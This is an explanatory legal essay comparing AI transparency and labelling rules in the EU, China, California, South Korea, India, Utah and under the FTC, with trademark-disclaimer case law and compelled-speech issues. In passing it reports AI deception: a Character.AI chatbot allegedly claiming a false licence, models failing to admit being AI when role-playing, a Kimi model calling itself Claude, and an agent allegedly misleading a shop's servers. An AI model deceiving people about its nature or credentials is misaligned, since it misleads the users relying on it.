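The AI Act treats providers and deployers differently. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system professionally, so a person who posts a deepfake on social media for private reasons is not a deployer and doesn't have to label it.

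In the EU, providers must design a chatbot so that people know from the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. They use the average consumer from European trademark law as a starting point, but under them this person should have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. Someone who knows that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

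A sentence in the terms of service does not meet the disclosure requirement, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but services that give health or financial advice, or offer companionship, may need to repeat it. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. The UK AI Security Institute found that many models fail to do this when playing a role. The guidelines on Article 50 are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

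The Commission goes further for AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. They must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. A seller who receives a message from a shopping agent would then know whom it represents, but not who made it. The rule doesn't apply when software deals only with other software, so an agent that misled only a shop's servers, as Amazon alleged of Perplexity's Comet, would probably fall outside it.

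Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Source code, very short strings of characters and ordinary editing help are exempt. The marking requirement is the only part of Article 50 that the EU delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, six days before Article 50 did. It gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the marks, and that deadline has now passed. The Omnibus also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or August 2028, which may explain why some people think the whole Act is on hold.

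Deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can notice without special tools, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. A deepfake here is an image, recording or video that resembles something real, or plausibly real, and would falsely appear authentic. For satire, fiction and art, a discreet label that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review.

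The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, so one with €4 million in turnover could owe at most €120,000. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build a chatbot on their own model, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and national authorities supervise most others.

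### The Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is more specific. Signatories commit to marking images, audio, video and document files with both a digitally signed record in the file's data and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry such a record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark.

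Signatories must also offer a free way to check for their marks. For now, they may restrict text detectors to verified experts because the detectors are less reliable, which is why ordinary readers can't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from regulators.

Under the Code, signatories only have to record whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code encourages them to add the name of the AI system, the provider's company name and the time, and says they "may" add the model's identifier and version number. A company can therefore follow every mandatory part of the Code without its files identifying the AI system or its provider.

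### China, California, South Korea and India

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. Services whose output could confuse or mislead the public must add a visible or audible label, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. All AI-generated files must also carry hidden data that includes the provider's name or a code for it. The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding the labels.

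Platforms in China must check uploaded files for hidden data that marks them as AI-generated, and tell viewers if they find it. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they must say that it may be AI-generated. If there is no hidden data or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI content. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve labels and marks that others have added, so a label is more likely to survive an upload in China. China's rules have no penalties of their own and rely on those in its existing internet and data laws.

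California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect in January 2026, but AB 853 delayed it to August 2. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. As far as technically feasible, they must put hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems make. The data must give, directly or through a link to a web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The companies must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label, which only has to identify the content as AI-generated.

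SB 942 does not cover text. Each day of a violation carries a separate $5,000 penalty, so a 30-day violation could cost $150,000. Only the state's attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also requires large platforms to show users any provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly stripping it. Camera makers must offer a similar feature from 2028.

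South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, to label its output, and to disclose clearly when realistic images, sound or video are synthetic. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in practice compliance still depends on businesses' willingness to follow the rule.

India's 2026 amendments to its rules for online intermediaries require prominent labels on realistic synthetic media and, where feasible, permanent data that identifies the service used to make it. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answers. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels cover at least 10% of the screen. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its immunity from liability for what its users post.

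### Bots that pose as people or professionals

California's first bot law, in force since 2019, forbids only using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. An operator that discloses the bot is not liable under it.

SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was, whether or not the operator intends to deceive. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. The law excludes ordinary customer-service bots. Injured users can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, which makes this one of the few rules in the table that ordinary people can enforce themselves.

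Pennsylvania says a Character.AI chatbot claimed a false licence. A notice that the chatbot is AI would not have corrected that claim. California already restricted titles such as "M.D." to licensed people, and AB 489 applies those restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither the advertising nor the chatbot may suggest that a licensed human is providing the advice, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. A chatbot that merely sounds like a doctor would be harder to judge than one called "Doctor of psychiatry".

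In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it when someone clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as when an AI collects health information and gives medical advice. Utah's approach resembles the UK Institute's proposal that models should answer sincere questions honestly. The Institute found that most people don't ask directly, which weakens this approach. Someone who suggests a video call instead, for example, may not have made a clear enough request to require disclosure.

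### The FTC's impersonation rule

A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is much closer to trademark law. It forbids falsely posing as a government body or business, or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, including endorsement or sponsorship by it. The falsehood must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do. Trademark owners can't sue under the rule, but the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone owns a valid mark.

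The rule plainly covers the fake version of Google's Bard that stole people's logins. It could also cover a reseller that serves a Qwen model as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, since buyers would wrongly believe they were getting OpenAI's service. It fits a model's accidental claim to be Claude much less well. Even if the claim affected a customer's choice, the FTC can get civil penalties only if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was deceptive and against the rule. A company that kept ignoring reports of the error would have a weaker excuse than one that fixed it in three days, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi K3.

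When the FTC adopted its impersonation rule in early 2024, it proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes. It also proposed making companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation, which could have affected sellers of voice-cloning software. The FTC does not seem to have adopted either proposal. The existing rule covers impersonation of a company's officers, so a scammer who clones a chief executive's voice to sell a fake investment may break it. It doesn't cover cloning a grandson's voice, although fraud laws still apply. Authors such as Jane Friedman probably don't count as businesses, so they have to rely on false endorsement and likeness laws.

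### "Made by AI" and "made by whom"

Suppose a Paris advertising agency generates a realistic picture of a minister at a protest, and the model adds Getty's watermark. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the model's provider to make sure that software can detect the picture as AI-generated, and requires the agency to label it visibly when publishing it. No rule in the Act requires anyone to remove the watermark, or to say whether Getty supplied or approved the picture.

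The label would correct a viewer's belief that the scene happened, but not a mistaken belief that Getty had given permission, which is a matter for trademark law and mostly outside the scope of labelling law.

A label could make matters worse for a newspaper. Article 50 exempts AI text that an editor has reviewed, so a responsible paper will rarely need to label an article. If a website publishes an invented article under the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's name with the required AI label, readers may wrongly conclude that the Star-Telegram now publishes AI text without checking it, and think less of the newspaper. The labelling rule probably wouldn't apply if a chatbot showed the same article to a single user, because it covers only published text.

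Hidden data in AI-generated pictures could be very useful as evidence. In London, Getty had to prove its case separately for each version of Stable Diffusion. Under SB 942, a new picture's data should show which version made it and when, if the data survives. Getty's lawyers could collect pictures bearing its watermark from the web and sort them by model without waiting for discovery. Getty still could not recover damages for a missing label under SB 942 or the AI Act. It could complain to an EU regulator, but any fine would go to public funds.

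EU consumer law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. As the European Commission notes, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading people about a product's main characteristics. It also covers marketing that creates confusion with a competitor's trademark or trade name. A service that sold a cheap model to the public as GPT-5 could break both rules. But the directive protects consumers, and many buyers of API access are businesses, which would need to use contract or national competition law.

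### How courts treat disclaimers

American courts accept disclaimers more readily when they are specific. In *Prestonettes v. Coty* (1924), a company bought genuine Coty face powder, pressed it into compacts and sold them in its own packaging. The Supreme Court let the company use Coty's name on a label saying that it had no connection with Coty and had made the compacts itself from Coty's loose powder and its own binder. These details left buyers with little to be confused about.

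Vague or inconspicuous notices do much worse. In 1985 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Georgia, upheld a ban on Battlin' Bulldog Beer, whose cans showed a bulldog in a red sweater with a "G" on it, much like the University of Georgia's mascot. The cans carried a notice denying any link with the university, but the court thought it was hard to spot on a single can and practically invisible on a six-pack.

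In *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987), the Second Circuit held that a company that wants to keep using a confusing name with a disclaimer must produce evidence that the disclaimer would significantly reduce the confusion. Showtime had used the slogan "Showtime & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore", which some people took to mean that the rival television channels had joined forces. The court cited research suggesting that disclaimers often don't work, especially short ones that use negative words such as "not". In a different case that year, the same court accepted a disclaimer because the risk of confusion was modest to begin with.

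A mandated AI label is unlikely to meet the Second Circuit's standard on its own, because it doesn't mention the trademark owner. It might still help a defendant if the plaintiff claims that people mistake a synthetic picture for a real Getty photograph, since the label identifies the picture as AI-generated. It could also support an argument that viewers will treat a distorted logo as a glitch. Including the label is weak evidence of good faith because the law requires it, but omitting it could suggest bad faith.

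The defendant could test the label by adding a group to the survey described earlier for invented articles and showing that group the mandated words "AI-generated" above the article. If net confusion were 30% without the label and 28% with it, the label would be nearly useless as a defence. If net confusion with the label were only 5%, a court should take the label seriously, even though it doesn't mention the newspaper.

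No labelling law makes compliance a defence to a trademark claim. Recital 137 of the EU AI Act states that meeting the Act's transparency duties does not show that a system or its output is lawful under other EU or national law.

A label modelled on *Prestonettes* would be more useful, for instance "Made with Stable Diffusion. Getty Images did not supply or approve this picture." Removing the logo would usually be simpler.

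### Does a model have to give its real name?

None of these rules clearly obliges a chatbot to give its true name when a user asks. According to the European Commission, the notice required in the EU concerns the "artificial, non-human nature" of what the person is talking to. A Kimi model that says "I'm Claude, an AI made by Anthropic" meets that requirement even though it gives the wrong name and developer.

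California comes closest to requiring a chatbot to identify its model correctly. SB 942 requires the system's name and version, but only in the hidden data of images, video and audio. China requires the provider's name or code in the file's data, not in the chatbot's reply, and India's identifier also applies to the file. A company may therefore have to name its model correctly in an image's hidden data even if the model gives the wrong name in chat.

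Under the AI Act, a business that retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own name becomes a provider itself, but neither Article 50 nor the Code requires it to disclose whose technology it started from. Article 50 would not have required Cursor to mention Kimi when selling Composer 2 in Europe.

There is a reasonable case for not requiring more. Many businesses sell other companies' products under their own brand, and supermarkets don't usually have to say which factory made their biscuits. A duty to name the underlying model would also reveal commercial arrangements. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by letting a chatbot decline to name its model but requiring any name it gave to be correct. Anthropic's published rules for Claude already make this distinction. Consumer-protection law might achieve the same result when a false name affects a purchase,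 although no American court appears to have applied it to a false name given by accident.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that forces people to say something can violate the First Amendment. Mandatory labels on political satire are the clearest example of this problem. AB 2839, a 2024 California law on election deepfakes, required parodies to carry a label with text at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, argued that the label would fill his screen, and a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024.

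Supporters of labels rely mainly on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising when it is reasonably related to preventing deception. "This voice is AI-generated" in an advertisement fits that description well. The argument is much weaker for novels and cartoons, which aren't advertising. SB 942 should be easier to defend than the election law because the data is hidden and users choose whether to add the visible label. The EU's special treatment of art and satire addresses the same concern, although satirists may not trust regulators to recognise satire.

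Hidden data raises a privacy problem. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, objected to an earlier draft of the EU Code, arguing that general data-protection law wasn't a sufficient safeguard because people disagree about which parts of a signed record count as personal data. A record that identifies who made a video could endanger an activist. Under the European Commission's final Code, signatories are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Naming the company and the model is much less risky than naming the user, so this objection is only a weak argument against a label that names the AI that made a picture.

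### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch off its watermark, because the software that adds the watermark runs there too. The European Commission applies Article 50 to complete open-source systems, such as chatbots, but not to developers that publish only a model for others to build on. It only encourages those developers to add marks. The legal duty therefore falls on the many small businesses that turn the model into a product. WITNESS wanted the Code to have stronger requirements for open-weight models.

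From January 1, 2027, under California's AB 853, websites that let Californians download models must not knowingly offer generative systems that don't add the required data. This could reach more models than a duty on each business would. However, a site may not know whether a model complies, and users can modify the model after downloading it or get it from a site abroad.

Critics are right that neither approach will stop a determined forger. This matters most for fake bylines and cloned voices, where the person responsible often wants to mislead people. But much of the confusion described so far came from companies that weren't trying to deceive anyone, such as Stability with its watermarks. Labelling duties are more likely to work on companies like that because they can be identified and have a business to lose.

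### Cost to small developers

Building a watermark, a signed record and a public detector is a lot of work for a small company, and the rules reduce that burden. SB 942 exempts any service with a million monthly users or fewer. The EU has no such exemption, but small companies face lower maximum fines and can use marks and detectors that other companies supply. Signatories of the European Commission Code that have fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run very large numbers of detector checks, but must give journalists, researchers and regulators unlimited free access.

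If services used another company's marking technology, a few large developers would control the marks that everyone else depends on. Under California's exemption, a lookalike app with 50,000 users can mislead all of them without having to mark anything. Requiring small services to state the provider's name accurately in plain text would be cheaper. It needs no watermark or detector, and it would give users information that most existing labels omit.
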